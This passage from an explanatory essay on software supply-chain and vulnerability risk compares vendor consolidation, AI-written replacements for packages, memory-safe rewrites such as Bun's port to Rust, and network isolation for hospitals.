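| What happens to the loss per victim | c | The shared product's yearly risk must be below |
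|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as with most stolen files | 1 | 10% |
| It grows because victims wait for the same technicians, as in the earlier repair example | 5.5 | 1.8% |
| It grows in step with the number of victims | 10 | 1% |

Consolidation is therefore easier to justify as a defense against data theft than against shutdowns. A patient who needs treatment is much worse off if every clinic has closed than if only one has, but a patient whose records leak is not much worse off if other clinics' records leak too.

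Any estimate of q has to account for bigger products attracting more attackers. A clinic that decides alone may also consolidate too readily, for the same reason that airlines might all choose one type of aircraft.

A managed service, in which the supplier runs the program on its own servers, goes further. The supplier can update the program without waiting for customers to act, which removes most of the variation in versions. In return, customers are subject to the supplier's prices and have no alternative during an outage like Microsoft's in November 2026. They also have to move their data and retrain their staff. The best evidence for consolidation is still Chu and Cavusoglu's finding that firms with fewer vendors had fewer breaches, though better management may partly explain this.

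Programmers can consolidate too, by using a few large packages instead of many small ones. In the LWN discussion *Sick of "many dependencies" framing* (2026), one reader objected that this only hides the state of the code. Another replied that every extra maintainer makes it more likely that one of them is malicious or has lost control of an account. The second argument holds even if the amount of code stays the same. If each maintainer has a one-in-1,000 chance of either problem in a year, a program that relies on 80 maintainers has a risk of about 8%, compared with about 1% for one that relies on ten.

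### Replacing components with custom code

A project can also drop a package and write the part it needs. Hoyt (2026) points out in *Every dependency you add is a supply chain attack waiting to happen* that even tools that only developers use are a risk. The compromise of one such tool, the security scanner Trivy, led to the compromise of the package LiteLLM.

AI has made it easier to write custom code instead of relying on a shared package. In *The fate of “small” open source*, Willison (2025) quotes Nolan Lawson, who wrote a tiny package called blob-util. Lawson asks why anyone would accept the supply chain risk of a package like his when a language model can write the few functions they need. He thinks the time of such small packages is over.

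Schneier's April 2026 essay for CSO describes the extreme case of this idea, "instant software", the made-to-order programs described earlier. Attackers who find one flaw can now use it against everyone who runs the same program. Instant software would take away that advantage, and attackers would usually have no copy of the code to study.

Schneier's optimism depends on models learning to find and remove flaws as they write code. He expects that to favour defenders in new software, though not necessarily in old software. He says the code AI writes today is generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because the people asking for it don't understand security. He also says much instant software will stay on networks for years, and some people will upload theirs to shared libraries, where attackers can read it.

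On the other hand, new code may repeat mistakes that older projects corrected long ago. One example is uutils, a Rust rewrite of the GNU command-line tools, although it is a public project and not an AI's private code. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* reviews the 44 CVEs that Canonical disclosed in uutils and finds that a surprising number come from behaving differently from the GNU version. For example, one mistyped command that makes the GNU program ask for more information made the uutils version try to stop every program it could.

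Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, found three of the flaws still present in a fully updated copy of Ubuntu 26.04. Because of one flaw, a program could save a command's output in a file that other users of the machine could read. GNU's version keeps that file private. Funk works on GNU coreutils and admits that he may be overestimating the harm. But uutils had experienced developers and a paid audit, which a clinic's custom code will usually lack.

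The age of code matters too. Google (2024) reports that the number of remaining vulnerabilities falls exponentially as code gets older, and that most are in new or recently changed code. If the flaws in a package halve every two years, one in 32 remains after ten years. A custom replacement a tenth as long would start with a tenth of the original number, about three times as many as the old package has left. It would have fewer only if it were less than one thirty-second as long.

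Some replacements easily pass that test. A project that needs 50 lines from a 3,000-line package would write one-sixtieth as much code. The calculation assumes that new code is equally flawed whoever writes it, and it is based on flaws that people have found. If AI keeps finding decades-old flaws, old packages contain more undiscovered flaws than the curve suggests.

A project that replaces a package with its own code also stops receiving other people's fixes. Outside researchers won't look for flaws in code they can't see, and the owner won't get CVE notices about it. There is little direct evidence on whether such replacements prevent break-ins. They make the most sense for simple jobs such as formatting dates, where the main danger in using a package is a malicious update, and the least for encryption or for reading complicated files from strangers, where small mistakes can be serious.

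### Removing whole classes of flaws

In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Alex Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that defenders should not rely on fixing flaws one at a time. Maintainers are already overloaded, Gaynor writes, but many of the flaws have the same form and cause. If developers make that form impossible, they remove every instance at once, including those nobody has found.

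Gaynor gives the example of an old codebase of a few hundred thousand lines. Every database query in it was open to SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types becomes part of a command to the database. He and the team wrote one function that kept the command and the visitor's text apart, rather than reviewing each query. They moved every query to this function, and an automatic check then rejected any new code that reached the database another way. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two, and they did not come back.

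A team that can't keep up with simple fixes may feel it has no time for such a project. Gaynor accepts that the work will delay some individual fixes, and he recommends small steps that each bring some benefit. By his count, this approach would work against six of the ten most common causes of vulnerabilities known to be exploited in 2025, including the top three. Better tools can make the other four less likely to recur but can't rule them out.

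Security work is easier to share than it looks. Web frameworks such as Django and React treat a visitor's text as text by default, not as part of the page's code. This makes one kind of mistake rare across thousands of otherwise different websites, even if their developers never think about it.

In C and C++, a faulty program can read or write memory outside the space it has reserved, and attackers often use such errors to take control. In Rust, a memory-safe language, the compiler rejects many of these errors, and checks in the running program stop others. The think tank IFP cites estimates that memory errors account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code.

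The best measurements come from Android. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google caught it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. In 2025, memory-safety vulnerabilities made up less than 20% of Android's total for the first time.

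The comparison somewhat favors Rust, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if they had found only one in every 100, the rate would be 20 per million lines, or one-fiftieth of the older figure. Rust did not slow the developers down either. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google withdrew medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

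Isolation limits the damage from flaws that remain. In the Rust near-miss, Android's memory manager put inaccessible gaps next to large blocks of memory, so a program that ran past the end of a block would crash instead of overwriting something useful. Under Chrome's "Rule of 2", a component may have no more than two of three dangerous properties: reading untrusted data, using an unsafe language, and running with high privileges.

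A smaller interface gives attackers less to target. *Dependencies are a Liability* (2026) compares unneeded code to unused services on a server, which an administrator should switch off. Removing unneeded code takes little effort and works against every class of flaw.

### What safer languages leave

None of the 44 CVEs in uutils was a buffer overflow or other classic memory error. GNU coreutils has had at least eight such errors since 2021, according to corrode's list, and Ubuntu's *USN-8697-1* describes another in the copy that Ubuntu 26.04 still offers. corrode notes that GNU coreutils is 40 years old, and that an audit that found no memory errors doesn't prove there are none.

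The largest group of uutils flaws involved timing. A program checked a file by name and then used the name again, and another user could swap in a different file between the two steps. Rust's compiler can't prevent this, because the change happens outside the program. In version 26.04, Ubuntu therefore kept GNU's tools for copying, moving and deleting files.

An AI-assisted search of Rust software had similar results. Sergei G (2026), in *rust-in-peace*, confirmed 63 findings by reproducing each one in the real program. They included crashes, inputs that made a program extremely slow, and ordinary logic errors. Maintainers had fixed or otherwise resolved 33. Some of the flaws were two or three layers below the application, so their fixes, like those described earlier, can stall before reaching users.

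A safer language does not stop supply chain attacks either. On 20 August 2026 the Rust security team learned that someone had released a version of the popular package arrayref with a malicious dependency, as *Атака на пакет arrayref Rust* (2026) reports. The attacker had probably compromised the package author's computer or account. The malicious code ran while developers were building their own programs, so the attack didn't depend on a memory error.

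Moving to one language also creates a new shared component. Most Rust programs rely on the same standard library, which uses unsafe code internally. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI system to find memory flaws in the library, including some that code written entirely in safe Rust could trigger. This is the monoculture problem on a small scale, but a single repair to the library also helps every program that adopts it, and the Android figures suggest that moving to Rust is worth this risk.

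### What AI-assisted rewriting costs

Rewriting old programs in a safer language used to cost too much for most projects. Jarred Sumner changed that estimate in May 2026 by porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives these figures.

| | |
|---|---|
| Original code | 535,496 lines |
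| Time until the port was merged | 11 days |
| Copies of Claude working at once, at peak | About 64 |
| Cost at list prices | About $165,000 |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year |

That is about 31 cents per original line, not counting Sumner's own time or the work after the merge. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. Unlike many projects, Bun also had a large test suite written in a different language from its code, so he could run the tests unchanged on the new version. For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote the change and at least two others, which saw only that change, looked for reasons it was wrong.

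The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and the new version repaired 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. One mistake carried over from the Zig code could make the program write just past the end of a list, but Rust's check caught it and stopped the program. Zig can make the same check, but Bun's Zig versions for macOS and Linux left it out.

Nobody appears to have published a count of Bun's vulnerabilities before and after the port, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026), an outside summary of changes to Bun, lists 36 reachable security issues that Sumner addressed two days after the merge, but it does not show how many came from the old code. His team has since completed 11 rounds of AI security review.

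The port also kept many of the old program's coding patterns. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers do things that the compiler can't check. It estimated that developers could convert about 9,300 of them to safe code but that about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe, often because Bun calls components in C and C++.

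A faithful translation of Bun into Rust would copy the mistakes behind two earlier vulnerabilities, neither of which involved memory. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-24910*, a package from outside npm could pass as trusted by using the name of a trusted one. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-21548* (2024), the other vulnerability came from failing to check input properly.

Later comparisons will be hard to interpret because so much else has changed. Bun 1.4, the first Rust release, came out on 20 August with many new features and fixes for over 2,900 issues (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counts 15,800 changes by an automated account in one month, against 790 by Sumner. If new code has the most flaws, changes at that pace could offset some of the gain from the safer language.

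Other projects are moving in smaller steps. Kling (2026) announced in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that the Ladybird browser would replace parts of its C++ code with Rust. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a C component that reads GIF images. The new version ran as fast as the old one, but the translation still needed human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

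Differential fuzzing means feeding the same generated inputs to the old and new programs and looking for differences in their outputs. Runtime Verification used it on a Rust version of a small part of an operating system's kernel, because a safe rewrite must also work correctly. Differential fuzzing would probably have caught some of the differences between uutils and GNU coreutils, but it can't find a mistake that both versions share.

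### Vendors, small projects and hospitals

A large vendor can afford to remove classes of flaws, and its users gain the most because one change protects all of them. Most flaws appear in new code, so the vendor can start by writing new code in a safe language, as Android did, and then port only the old components that read untrusted data. It can also pay for audits of the packages it shares with its competitors.

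For a small project, the first step is to drop packages it barely uses and choose a framework with safe defaults. At Bun's rate, translating a 20,000-line tool would cost about $6,200. A volunteer might find a sponsor for that, but would also need good tests and enough time to understand the result. Without those tests and that time, a small project would do better to keep its old code and limit what the program can access.

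A hospital that can't rewrite the software in an old ultrasound machine can put the machine on a separate part of its network, where only the server that stores the images may contact it. An attacker who could previously have reached the machine from any of, say, 500 computers would then have to take over that server first. Schneier suggests that AI could also inspect incoming data and block attacks before they reach software that nobody can patch, though such a filter would miss some attacks.

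A managed service suits most hospitals for email and office software, because they are unlikely to patch as quickly as the supplier. Patient records need more care because the loss per victim rises sharply when every hospital fails at once. A hospital can reduce that loss by keeping an offline copy of essential records and practising how to work on paper. If every hospital did so and c fell from 5.5 to 2, a shared records system would have to be less than half as likely to fail as the separate ones to be the better choice, instead of less than a fifth as likely.
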